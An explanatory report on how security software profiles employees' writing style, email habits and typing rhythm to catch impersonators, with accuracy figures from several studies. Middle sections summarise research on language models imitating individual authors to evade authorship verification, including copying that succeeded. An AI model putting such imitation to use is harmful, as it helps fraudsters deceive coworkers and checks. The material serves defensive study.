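# Behavioral baselining of individual employees by defensive AI: how it works, how accurate it is and what it costs

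## What a behavioral baseline is and which impersonators it is meant to catch

A behavioral baseline, or profile, is a statistical model of how one employee normally writes, types or uses company systems. Security software builds the model from the employee's past activity, compares it with new activity under the same name, and raises an alert when the two differ too much. The aim is to catch impersonation, meaning activity under an employee's name that someone else carries out. Unlike a password check, which tests identity once at sign-in, a baseline can keep testing it afterwards. This approach assumes that habits are harder to steal than passwords.

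Behavioral baselines are meant to catch intruders who use an employee's real account, as happened in a fraud against Unatrac. In April 2018 the company's chief financial officer followed a link in an email and typed his login details into a page that imitated the Office 365 sign-in screen. According to the FBI affidavit, as reproduced on the website ccinfo.nl, an intruder then entered the account at least 464 times in two weeks, mostly from internet addresses in Nigeria, and used it to send payment requests with fake invoices to Unatrac's finance team. Staff believed the requests were real and made about 15 payments, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The US Justice Department put the total at nearly $11 million. Because the requests came from the CFO's own mailbox, a check on the sender's address would have found nothing wrong, but the sign-ins probably came from very different locations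 than the CFO's usual ones.

Wording can also give an impersonator away. Fortune (2022) described a thief who hacked the mailbox of a human resources employee at the Grand Rapids school district and stole $2.8 million by persuading a finance colleague to change the bank account that received health insurance payments. One message included a request to "please kindly update" the records, words the human resources employee later told police she never uses. This is a nearly ideal case for a baseline of writing style, but she recognized the phrase after the theft, when she knew which messages to look at. Software would have to pick it out of a short, polite email among thousands of ordinary ones.

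### Four situations that look alike

A criminal who forges the sender doesn't need to break into the employee's account and can instead write from an address that closely resembles the real one. The Justice Department's *Georgia Woman Admits to $1 Million Wire Fraud* describes two people who imitated the address of an employee at a West Virginia business, after which a vendor sent them more than $1 million. A baseline of that employee's sign-ins would not have caught the fraud, because there was nothing unusual in the account's activity. A profile of the employee's writing could help only if the system that received the message held one, which is plausible when the target is a colleague and unlikely when it is an outside vendor. Checking the sender's address is the more natural defense.

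A personal baseline is best suited to catching account takeover, as in the Unatrac case, because the activity before the theft is genuine and the thief brings different habits to the same account. Criminals still use account takeover on a large scale. In April 2026 an Ohio jury convicted three more men in a $215 million scheme, bringing the total to 25 defendants, and the Justice Department said the fraud organizations behind it had hacked their targets to get into email accounts. However, whoever steals a mailbox also gets the samples needed to imitate its owner's writing style. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, warns that chat generators can quickly produce emails mimicking a chief executive. Such imitation threatens a writing profile more directly than a profile of typing or sign-ins, which a thief cannot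 copy just by reading old messages.

The baseline fails in a more basic way against a hired impostor, a person employed under a false identity. The employer begins to collect behavior only once the impostor starts work, so the profile describes the impostor, and even a year of consistent typing and writing would not show whether the name on the contract is true. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, issued by the United States and ten allied governments in July 2026, describes North Koreans who get remote technical jobs with forged or borrowed documents. Stand-ins may attend the interviews. Helpers abroad hide the workers' locations by running "laptop farms", rooms of company-issued computers that the workers control from a distance.

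Inconsistent behavior can still be a clue. According to the alert, these workers often operate in teams, and the person a manager deals with may change with the time of day. Software that had learned one operator's habits might notice the change, but if the profile was built from several people's activity from the start, the mixture would look normal. Other clues require no personal history, such as the keystroke delay that led Amazon to a contractor whose laptop someone was operating from far away.

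An employee who misuses their own access is not an impersonator, so their typing rhythm and writing style will match the baseline. A baseline of file access may flag a sudden bulk download, but confirming the employee's identity does not show what they intend. A step-up check, which demands extra proof of identity when activity looks unusual, can help resolve a suspected takeover, but a dishonest employee will pass it. Security teams often call both situations "insider threat", meaning harm done by someone with authorized access, whether the real employee or a person using that employee's account. The shared label obscures whether the employee named in an alert is a suspect or the victim of a takeover.

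### From activity log to alert

An early academic experiment shows, in simple form, the steps that such systems share. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, compared six ways of detecting "masqueraders", people who use somebody else's computer account. They used commands typed on Unix, an operating system that people often control with short typed instructions.

1. Collect events. The system's accounting log supplied the first 15,000 commands of each of about 70 users, which took some of them days to produce and others months.
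2. Extract features, the measurable properties that the model will use. The researchers kept the user and the name of each command. They left out the arguments, such as the name of the file a person opened, because of privacy concerns, although they would have liked to analyze them.
3. Learn a profile. The first 5,000 commands of each of 50 users served as that user's history.
4. Score new activity. Each method gave every later block of 100 commands an anomaly score, a number that says how far the block departs from the profile.
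5. Compare the score with a threshold, the level beyond which the system acts.
6. Respond. The experiment stopped at an alarm. A company's system might notify an analyst, demand a step-up check or lock the account.

The simplest method, "uniqueness", illustrates the fourth step. A command that the user has never typed before adds 1 − (U_k / U) to the block's total, where U is the number of users and U_k is the number who have used the command before. With 50 users, a command that nobody has used adds 1, and a command that 40 have used adds 0.2. A command that the user has typed before lowers the total, and lowers it most when few other users type it. The score is the total divided by the number of commands in the block, and the alarm threshold was 0.2319.

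Other methods tracked the order of commands. In one test, a masquerader repeated three commands that the account's owner had used before, but in a sequence that included steps the owner had never taken. The methods that tracked movement from one command to the next raised alarms, but Uniqueness gave the activity a low score, because a profile detects only departures in the features it contains.

Profiles also need updating as people change, but an update can add an undetected masquerader's activity to the definition of normal. To reduce this risk in the uniqueness method, Schonlau and colleagues set a second, stricter threshold and added new activity to the history only when its score fell below it. Precautions like this don't catch a hired impostor, because the history contains only the impostor's own behavior.

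### Counting the errors

Two kinds of mistake are possible, and reducing one usually increases the other. To measure them, Schonlau and colleagues inserted blocks from the 20 remaining users into the records of the 50. The table shows the results for a method that tracked how users moved from one command to the next. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

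| Who produced the block | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Masquerader | 164 | 73 | 237 |
| Genuine user | 319 | 4,444 | 4,763 |
| Total | 483 | 4,517 | 5,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of genuine activity that the system wrongly flags, here 319 of 4,763 blocks, or 6.7%. The miss rate is the share of impostor activity that it accepts as genuine, here 73 of 237 blocks, or about 31%. Researchers in biometrics, the recognition of people by physical or behavioral traits, call these the false non-match rate and the false match rate. The base rate is the share of all checked activity that is impersonation, just under 5% in this experiment. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real attack, here 164 of 483, or 34%.

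The method wrongly flagged fewer than 7 in 100 genuine blocks, yet two in three of its alarms were for the rightful user. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the method, and at most employers impersonation is presumably far rarer than one block in twenty, so precision there would be even lower.

Studies often report a single figure, the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. The EER is convenient for comparing methods, but an employer who wants few false alarms would choose a threshold well away from that one and accept many more misses. The best methods in the Unix experiment missed about 70% of masquerader blocks when the false alarm rate was 1% and about 30% when it was 5%, so their EER must lie between 5% and 30%.

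The researchers set four of the methods to a target false alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rates ranged from 1.4% to 6.7%. False alarms often came in long runs for the same user, so an average rate can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Different methods tended to go wrong on different users. Detection also took time. With false alarms held at 1%, the methods caught between 15% and 30% of intrusions after the first block of 100 commands, and all but the weakest caught roughly 40% to 50% after ten blocks.

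These figures do not apply directly to a modern office, because the data were sparse and the stand-in intruders were ordinary users doing their own work. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case, reasoning that a real intruder would probably behave more unusually. But the test was easier in one respect, since none of the stand-ins was trying to imitate the account's owner.

### From Unix commands to UEBA

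Researchers were profiling users for security before 2001. Schonlau and colleagues mention IDES, a research system described in 1988 that combined anomaly detection with recognition of known attack patterns. The commercial products they knew of relied on known patterns, which work well until an attacker tries something new. Detecting departures from a user's own history offered a possible way to catch new attacks.

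The commercial version was called user behavior analytics. Its techniques came partly from marketing, where companies had used them to predict what customers would buy. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term user and entity behavior analytics, or UEBA, for products that also baseline devices, servers and applications. Baselining these entities matters for impersonation because a stolen account often shows up as a familiar user on an unfamiliar machine. It also means that many UEBA alerts are based on facts about equipment and networks, and only loosely on what most people would call behavior.

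Security baselining checks whether the right person is using an account and whether the activity threatens harm, while productivity monitoring measures how much or how well someone works. Both can use the same records. The Unix log in the 2001 experiment included start and end times for every command, which the researchers ignored but a supervisor could have used as a timesheet. Likewise, the 2026 alert on North Korean workers advises online job platforms to look for accounts that stay logged in unusually long or show unnaturally high working hours. The two purposes therefore stay separate only as long as the employer limits what the data may be used for.

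### How common impersonation is

The fullest official count of email fraud comes from complaints to the FBI about business email compromise, in which criminals use email or another channel to cause unauthorized transfers of money. The FBI received 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The year before, it received 21,442 complaints, with reported losses of $2.77 billion. In 2025 the category made up about 2.5% of all complaints and almost 15% of all losses, and only investment fraud caused larger losses.

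It is unknown how much of this a baseline could have caught, because the published totals do not separate hijacked mailboxes from forged addresses, and they include individuals, such as home buyers, as well as companies. In an earlier notice, the FBI (2024) said only that the fraud is "frequently" carried out through compromised legitimate accounts. The 2025 report lists account takeover separately, with about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses, but that entry appears to cover customers' financial accounts, so it is probably not a count of stolen staff accounts.

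Figures for hired impostors are less complete. The FBI identified "dozens" of victim companies of the North Korean scheme through complaints. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that a single network of laptop farms used the stolen identities of at least 80 people to place workers at more than 100 US companies over several years, bringing in more than $5 million. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that many victims either do not know about the fraud or do not report it. The Justice Department says that some of these workers, besides collecting wages, have taken proprietary data and extorted their employers.

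None of these sources gives a base rate, because they count complaints, victims and dollars rather than the messages, sessions and keystrokes that a baseline checks. No official body publishes what share of these come from impersonators.

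## How a system learns an employee's writing style and email habits

*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) describes IdentityMailer, a research system designed to stop fraudulent messages that an intruder sends from an employee's real account. Ordinary spam filters look for signs of malice, such as a suspicious link or a forged sender, but mail from a hijacked account may have neither. IdentityMailer instead uses an email baseline to test whether the account's owner is likely to have written the message.

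### What IdentityMailer measures

The system turns each email into a list of numbers, one per feature. The table gives the features that Stringhini and Thonnard used on mail from Enron, an American energy company whose employees' messages became public during the investigation of its collapse.

| Group | Examples | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Letters and punctuation, function words, ways of writing dates and lists, richness of vocabulary, business terms | 534 |
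| Composition | Signature, attachment, quoted text, hour and day of sending, websites linked to | 42, plus one for each of 595 web domains |
| Interaction | Recipients and people copied in | One for each of 22,849 addresses and 3,000 domains, separately for the "To" and "CC" fields |

Most writing features are frequencies. If "although" appears twice in a 100-word email, its value is 0.02. Function words such as "although", "for" and "when" are useful because they serve mainly a grammatical purpose, so people need them whatever the subject.

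Composition and interaction features are either 1 or 0. An email sent on a Tuesday gets a 1 for Tuesday and a 0 for the other six days. Every address that anyone in the company has written to has its own feature, and addresses that nobody there has written to are grouped as "other". The profile can therefore show when an employee writes to an executive whom only other people normally contact.

### From past mail to a profile

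A user's own emails are not enough to show what is distinctive about them. If everyone in an office writes between nine and five on weekdays, those hours do not help identify anyone. IdentityMailer therefore picks one email by somebody else for every email by the user, taking colleagues in turn so that no single person dominates the comparison. It also includes mail from outside the company, which supplies examples of habits that are rare in that office but common elsewhere.

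A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting things into two classes, then learns to separate the user's emails from everyone else's. It represents each email as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sets. In its simplest form, the score is w · x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The sign of the score shows which side of the boundary the email is on. The weights differ from user to user, so the hour of sending may matter a lot for one employee and hardly at all for another.

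Comparing an employee with colleagues also makes imitation harder. An attacker who takes over a mailbox can read what its owner wrote, but not most of what the rest of the company wrote, so the attacker cannot easily tell which of the owner's habits are unusual.

Once the profile exists, IdentityMailer checks each new email before it leaves the company.

1. The system computes the features of the email that the employee is trying to send.
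2. It compares them with the profile, and if they fit, the email goes out.
3. If they do not fit, the system holds the email and asks the sender to confirm their identity, for example with a code sent to their phone.
4. A correct answer releases the email. Otherwise the system discards it and may notify an administrator.
5. The system adds the features of every email it has let through to the user's history, and recalculates the profile daily or weekly.

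Checking outgoing mail gives the system a fuller record than a recipient's mail server would have, because the record includes everything the employee sends. The sender is also still available to answer a question, whereas a filter on the receiving end must classify the message without that answer.

In its last step, IdentityMailer updates the profile as people make new contacts. Stringhini and Thonnard argue that the identity check keeps forged mail out of the profile. However, a forged email that passes the comparison never triggers the check, so it can enter the profile. Schonlau and colleagues tried to limit the same risk in their Unix experiment.

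Stringhini and Thonnard consider the loss of privacy acceptable because the server keeps only the list of numbers for each email, not the text. The list still includes whom the employee wrote to, on which day and at what hour.

### What the test found

Stringhini and Thonnard tested the system on 126,075 emails from 148 Enron users. They divided each user's data into ten parts, trained the profile on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. The "forged" emails were ordinary messages by other people, which the system was supposed to identify as not the user's own.

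| Emails the user had sent | Forged emails caught | Genuine emails flagged | Genuine emails flagged, using writing features only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 12 (8.3%) | 22% |
| 8,000 | 96% | 1 in 58 (1.7%) | 9.8% |

Office workers sent about 33 emails a day, according to a report that Stringhini and Thonnard cite. At that rate, an employee with a history of 1,000 emails would have to confirm their identity about 2.8 times a day. With a history of 8,000 emails, this falls to about 0.6 times a day, or three times in a working week. Stringhini and Thonnard consider this a reasonable burden in return for protection against fraud.

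Few people would send enough email for the better figure to apply to them. An employee who sends 33 emails a day needs about 30 working days to reach 1,000 and about a year to reach 8,000. The average Enron user in the test had sent 840 emails and the most active had sent 8,926, so the results for 8,000 emails probably describe a handful of heavy writers. Accuracy also depends on how regular a person's habits are. The system made almost no mistakes for some users, but people who mixed private and professional mail or often wrote at night could expect more false alarms than average.

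The test may also overstate the system's accuracy because this way of dividing the data usually mixes old and new messages. The profile can then learn from emails the user sent after the one it is judging, which is impossible in real use. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) warns that training on later data and testing on earlier data can make a detector look more effective than it is.

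In a second test, Stringhini and Thonnard used real malicious emails that customers had submitted to a security company. These included 546 spearphishing emails, which are fraudulent messages aimed at particular people or organizations. None came from a hijacked Enron account, so the researchers edited the sender's name on each message so that it appeared to come from each Enron user in turn. Profiles built from 200 emails caught about 80% of these messages, and profiles built from 1,000 or more caught about 90%.

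This relabeling makes the detection rate hard to interpret. The attackers had written to other companies in other years and had never seen the mailbox of the Enron employee whose name the researchers put on the message. Distinguishing their messages from an energy executive's mail is probably easier than spotting a thief who has read the executive's correspondence and replies to a colleague about a real invoice. Changing the recipient to one of the user's colleagues made no difference to detection for 143 of the 148 users, so unfamiliar addresses alone do not explain the result. But the subject matter and general character of the messages still came from outside Enron.

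Stringhini and Thonnard also altered the spearphishing emails to match each user's habits more closely. The most successful combination of changes let 8.4% more messages through on average, but it made the attack easier to detect for 43% of users. These were mechanical edits made in 2014, so they are weak evidence of what a person or a language model could do with the same mailbox.

The relabeling does not affect the false alarm figures, because they come from the users' own mail. False alarms are the main obstacle to using the system. Ho and colleagues put IdentityMailer's false alarm rate at 1% to 10% and call it "untenable in practice", since many organizations send tens of thousands of emails a day. At 10,000 emails a day, those rates would produce 100 to 1,000 false alarms daily. Under IdentityMailer's design, most of them would interrupt the sender and never reach a security analyst,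 which eases the burden on the security team but not on other staff.

### Why style alone is weak

Without the composition and interaction features, IdentityMailer wrongly flagged 22% of genuine emails from users with a history of 1,000 emails, or about seven interruptions a day (last column of the table). With a history of 8,000 emails, the rate was still 9.8%, or about three interruptions a day.

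Most work email is too short for stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Stringhini and Thonnard cite earlier research that found an author can be reliably identified only from about 250 words or more. In the Enron emails, 78% were shorter than that, and half had fewer than 100 words. If a writer uses "although" once in every 300 words, its absence from a 60-word email doesn't suggest that someone else wrote it, and the same is true of most of the 344 function words on the list. The phrase "please kindly update" in the Grand Rapids theft was a lucky exception.

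Tracking when and whom an employee emails makes up for some of this, but an intruder may match those habits without trying. Ho and colleagues found that more than 80% of the attacks they studied took place during the account owner's normal working hours. The Unatrac intruder wrote to the company's finance team, who were presumably among the chief financial officer's regular contacts. In a fraud like that, a profile would have to rely more on the wording.

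### Comparing texts as vectors

Newer methods replace the hand-made list of writing features with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in a space of many dimensions. It is trained on texts by many known authors until it places texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart. It can then also place texts by people who were not in the training data.

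To check a new message, the software computes its vector and measures the distance to vectors of texts that the employee is known to have written. The usual measure is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two vectors that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and the distance grows with the angle between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the software treats the texts as the work of one author.

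*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six such networks on Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. It used 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same author and 2,144 pairs by different authors, and repeated the test ten times with new pairs. The best network was a version of LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) that its developers had trained on Reddit posts. The mean distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups.

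LUAR's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.96. This is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair lies closer together than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 would be guesswork and 1 would be perfect. An AUC of 0.96 still leaves room for many mistakes because the two sets of distances overlap. The gap between their means was about 2.46 times the typical spread within each set. If both sets followed bell curves of equal width, the equal error rate would be about 11%, even on texts several times longer than a normal email.

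One advantage of LUAR for an employer is that the same network works for every employee. It needs only some samples of a new employee's writing, whereas IdentityMailer needs a separately trained model for each employee, which Ho and colleagues consider expensive to maintain.

Accuracy on email may be lower. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested LUAR on Enron emails, each with 20 candidate authors. LUAR picked the right author 71.3% of the time, and a simpler model that counted short sequences of letters and words did so 93.8% of the time. Both relied partly on the names at the end of messages and the text quoted from earlier ones. When these were removed, LUAR's accuracy fell to 58% and the simpler model's to 85%. An intruder using a stolen mailbox can copy its owner's signature, so a test that leaves signatures in will overstate how well the software recognizes the writer.

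Other researchers also build one model per person, but use neural networks. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, Dube (2025) reported high accuracy for networks that read emails character by character, but tested them on only two Enron senders, with 369 emails each. The AI-written fakes were also easy to detect because Dube had asked a language model to rewrite the genuine emails in the tone of the New York Times rather than the sender's.

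### Whether a language model can imitate a colleague

A writing profile won't help much to detect someone who has taken over an employee's email account if a language model can imitate that employee's style. Earlier research on imitation often used famous writers, whose work a model may have seen in training. More recent tests with ordinary people mostly suggest that simply prompting a model with a few samples of someone's writing does not fool authorship verification software.

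In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate the people who wrote a set of Enron emails, text messages and tweets. They tried four kinds of instruction, from a single sentence to a procedure with several stages, and tested the results with six verification methods. The methods rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate instructions did not consistently work better than simple ones. But the rejections were least confident for email, and one of the six methods was often inconclusive.

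Some methods rejected the AI imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations. Since no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of the ordinary texts, so it accepted at least four in ten texts by the wrong human author. Zeng and Nini suggest that networks like LUAR may be reacting partly to machine-written prose in general, which was less repetitive and more varied in vocabulary than the real authors' writing. If so, their results are weaker evidence that they would catch a fraudster who writes his own emails.

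Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models. They gave each one three reviews by the same person, asked for a review of a different kind of product, and counted the imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below the 0.265 threshold. Five models succeeded in at most 2.5% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5%, but largely by copying. With each of two types of instruction, its reviews contained about 700 sentences identical to sentences in the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 identical sentences when they compared the reviewers' own texts with each other.

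Copied sentences pose a limited threat to a workplace system. Stringhini and Thonnard point out that an attacker who reuses an old email can say only what the employee has already said, and that the system can require an identity check whenever a message's features exactly match those of an earlier one. A message that mixes copied sentences with a new request would be harder to catch with this check.

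Five of the six models imitated an author more closely when the author's own reviews were very similar to one another. This is a drawback for baselining, because people who write consistently are also the easiest to recognize from a profile. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent reviewers from a pool of 2,144, so the models might imitate a typical employee less well.

Gupta and Ishihara also review work by other researchers, who reported much higher success rates with stronger methods. The results therefore differ mostly because of how much effort the attacker makes, and the negative results apply best to an opportunist with an ordinary chatbot. Those results may also become outdated quickly. Gupta and Ishihara used models available in January 2026 and recommend repeating such tests as the technology improves.

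Neither experiment shows how verification software would perform on a two-line payment request, which gives it far less text to analyze than a 700-word review. The researchers also did not test the imitations on human recipients. Zeng and Nini note that an imitation may convince a colleague even if software would reject it.

### Genuine employees who do not write their own mail

Software that flags machine-written prose will also flag honest employees who write with AI, and there are probably many of them. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment at 66 firms in which workers with access to a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email.

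Malik and Awan measured how much of a person's style remains after such help. They trained software on each author's original messages, had an AI model rewrite other messages by the same people, and compared how often the software identified the author before and after the rewriting. When the AI rewrote Enron emails for clarity and professionalism, LUAR's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 18.8%. Random guessing among the 20 candidates would have been right 5% of the time. The simpler model's accuracy fell by 28.7 points, to about 65%.

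The main AI model in the experiment was small, but commercial assistants from OpenAI and Google had almost the same effect on LUAR. The test covered only 80 Enron messages, so the exact figures are uncertain, though a larger test on personal blogs showed a greater loss. Picking an author from a list is a different task from checking one employee's mail, so the results do not translate directly into a false alarm rate. Still, if software can no longer connect an email with its true author, a writing profile would probably flag the email.

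In one test, the authorship model LUAR identified all 20 bloggers when it could examine eight original posts at once. Its accuracy levelled off at around 50% when the posts had been rewritten, however many it examined.

Lighter use of AI reduces accuracy less. When Malik and Awan asked only for corrections to grammar and spelling, the simpler model's accuracy on Enron mail fell by 3.7 points, which could have been chance. But *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research in which even "minimal edits" and "grammar-only" instructions led to more formal, impersonal language with much less use of the first person.

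Telling employees to keep their own voice is unlikely to be enough. Malik and Awan included that instruction in one version of their request, and LUAR still lost most of its ability to recognize the author. Editing AI drafts by hand helps only partly. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to revise AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and letters of apology, until they sounded like themselves. The revisions brought the texts closer to each person's normal style, but by LUAR's measure they remained closer to AI writing than to anything the person had written alone. The participants judged the edited drafts just as typical of themselves as their unaided writing, so an employee who fails a style check after editing an AI draft may not know why.

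Some employees may also trigger more false alarms than others. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 workplace emails and found that those written by language models tended to be more formal and empathetic than those written by people. An employee who already writes that way would change little by using AI. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports an experiment with American and Japanese writers in which AI drafts pulled people's emails away from the norms of their own culture, especially when the draft's style clashed with those norms. If a company's assistant writes in an American style by default, its Japanese staff might set off more false alarms than their American colleagues. Neither study measured false alarms directly, so this risk is plausible but not established.

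Regular updates would gradually adapt the profile to an employee's AI-assisted style, but that style may be closer to their colleagues'. Malik and Awan found that rewritten texts by different people resemble each other more than the originals did. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people who revise their own work make small changes in many different directions, while AI edits are larger and push texts toward a common style. Once most of an office writes through the same assistant, a profile updated to match that style will have trouble telling colleagues apart. A thief who used the same assistant would also be harder to detect.

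An AI-text detector would not help the system identify suspicious messages. *Almost AI, Almost Human* tested detectors on human writing that an AI model had lightly polished.

One detector tested in *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) wrongly labeled about 7% of purely human texts as AI-written, but that rose to about 41% after GPT-4o made extremely minor changes. Three commercial detectors flagged between 32% and 65% of the texts after equally slight edits by another model. Even a correct result would show only that someone had used AI, which many employees and many fraudsters do.

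Executives have long caused the same problem by having assistants write their emails. Stringhini and Thonnard suggest learning a separate profile for each person who uses the account and accepting an email that fits any of them. That should reduce false alarms, but each added profile gives an intruder another pattern to match.

### Detectors tested on company mail

The systems researchers have tested on large amounts of real company mail depend much less on personal style. Ho and colleagues, working with the security company Barracuda Networks, studied 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations. They were looking for lateral phishing, in which an intruder uses one employee's account to send malicious links to other people.

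Their detector checks how many recipients an email has, whether anyone in the organization emailed a similar group in the previous month, whether the text contains typical phishing phrases, and how obscure the linked websites are. The obscurity of the linked websites and the number of recipients had the most influence. None of these features describes how a particular employee writes.

Ho and colleagues trained the detector on mail from April to June 2018 and tested it on 87 million emails from the following four months. It caught 96 of 110 known attacks, or 87.3%, and raised 316 false alarms, fewer than four per million emails. IdentityMailer's rate of 1 in 58 is about 17,000 per million. But because attacks are so rare, only 23.3% of the detector's alerts were real attacks. Its true detection rate may also be lower than 87.3%, since the known attacks exclude any that nobody reported and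 no method found.

The false alarm rate is low partly because the detector looks only for links. It would therefore miss an intruder who asks a colleague to pay an invoice, as in the Unatrac fraud. A personal baseline could in principle catch such a message, but it would raise far more false alarms.

Cisco's CAPE also covers payment requests. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a set of more than 90 small detectors, each looking for one sign of fraud, such as urgency, a request for credentials or a disguised address. CAPE gives each sign a weight and combines the results into a verdict.

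Many of the signs are also common in legitimate mail, so CAPE relies on context. Its Mail Graph component records who normally writes to whom, for the whole company and for individual users. This is a baseline of email habits, but not of writing style. It works well against a stranger who poses as the chief executive, because the stranger's address has no history with the recipient. It may be less useful against account takeover, because CAPE treats frequent past contact as strong evidence that an email is harmless, and a stolen account already has a history with its owner's contacts.

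Brabec and colleagues estimate that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 emails are attacks of the kind CAPE looks for. To measure precision, a team member checked a random sample of 10 to 50 flagged emails each working day. Over more than two years, precision stayed above 80% after an initial trial period, apart from one brief drop. Ho and colleagues reported a precision of 23.3%, but the two systems look for different attacks in different mail, so comparing these figures is not a fair test of the two designs.

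Brabec and colleagues could not measure how many attacks CAPE misses, because nobody knows how many fraudulent emails are among the millions it lets through. Privacy rules also kept them from examining most ordinary mail. They know of no public collection that represents both current fraud and normal business correspondence, since companies will not release such emails. Researchers who study writing profiles therefore keep using the Enron emails, which were written two decades before people could use chatbots to draft email.

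## How typing rhythm and input delay are used to check who is at the keyboard

Keystroke dynamics is the recognition of a person by the timing of their key presses and releases, which a stolen mailbox does not contain. It needs no special hardware and can work on texts too short for a writing profile. However, it only works on typed text, so a pasted paragraph or an email drafted by an AI assistant gives it almost nothing to measure.

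### From key presses to a distance

A keyboard reports which key moved and when it went down or came up. Software turns these times into three kinds of measurement:

- Dwell time is the time between pressing a key and releasing it.
- Flight time is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next.
- Digraph timing covers a pair of keys, usually from the first press to the second.

The names for these timings vary. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (Amin and Di Iorio, 2025) calls them hold time, up-down time and down-down time, but some researchers use "flight time" for the interval between two presses.

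Suppose an employee types "the" (the timings are invented). They press T at 0 milliseconds and release it at 95, press H at 140 and release it at 230, and press E at 210 and release it at 300. The dwell times are 95, 90 and 90 ms. The flight time from T to H is 45 ms, but from H to E it is −20 ms, because they pressed E before releasing H. The digraph timings are 140 ms for T and H and 70 ms for H and E.

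A simple profile stores the mean of each timing and how much it usually varies. The scaled Manhattan distance then compares a new sample with the profile:

distance = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is a timing in the new sample, mᵢ is the profile's mean for that timing and sᵢ is its usual variation. The table shows the formula applied to the sample above (A) and to one from a slower typist (B). All values except the scaled differences are in milliseconds.

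| Timing | Profile mean | Usual variation | Sample A | Scaled difference | Sample B | Scaled difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dwell, T | 90 | 10 | 95 | 0.5 | 120 | 3.0 |
| Dwell, H | 80 | 10 | 90 | 1.0 | 105 | 2.5 |
| Dwell, E | 84 | 12 | 90 | 0.5 | 108 | 2.0 |
| Flight, T to H | 60 | 30 | 45 | 0.5 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Flight, H to E | 10 | 20 | −20 | 1.5 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Distance | | | | 4.0 | | 12.0 |

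With a threshold of 8, the system would accept A and flag B. Dividing by the usual variation keeps erratic timings from dominating the result. In sample A, the flight time from T to H is 15 ms from its mean and the dwell time on H is 10 ms from its mean, but the dwell time adds twice as much to the distance because this person's dwell times are steadier.

Real systems use more timings than this. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) calculated 6n − 6 values for a password of n characters, or 42 for an eight-character password.

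### Models that learn to compare people

The formula works only if both samples contain the same keys in the same order. Embedding models don't have this restriction. They turn a series of keys and timings into a vector, much as LUAR, the network that compares writing styles, does with a text.

A common training method uses three samples at a time: an anchor (A), a second sample by the same person (P) and a sample by somebody else (N). If d is the distance between two vectors, the network's error on these three is

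loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + margin)

The loss is zero when the other person's sample is farther from the anchor than the same person's sample by at least the margin. Otherwise, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

Training can fail depending on how the third sample, the impostor's, is chosen. Parkinson and colleagues first used the most similar impostor sample available each time, and training collapsed. The networks put every sample at nearly the same point, so both distances were close to zero, the loss stayed at the margin and the vectors could not be used to tell people apart. Choosing the closest impostor sample that was still farther away than the person's own sample solved the problem.

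To enroll a new employee, the software passes a few typing samples through the trained network and averages the vectors. It scores later samples by their distance from that average. As with LUAR, one network serves every employee, but it must be trained on typing from enough other people to learn which differences matter.

### Passwords, free typing and continuous checks

Researchers distinguish fixed text, such as a password, where the user types the same characters each time, from free text, which is whatever the user writes. With fixed text, every timing in a new sample has a direct counterpart in the profile. Free text is harder because the software must separate the effect of the typist from the effect of the words.

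The two kinds of text suit different checks. A sign-in check usually examines how the password is typed, once per session. It might have had hundreds of chances to detect the Unatrac intruder, but only if the sign-in page had recorded key timings and the intruder had typed the password himself. It would not detect someone who sat down at an unlocked computer an hour after the owner signed in. Continuous checking covers that situation by scoring ordinary typing throughout the session.

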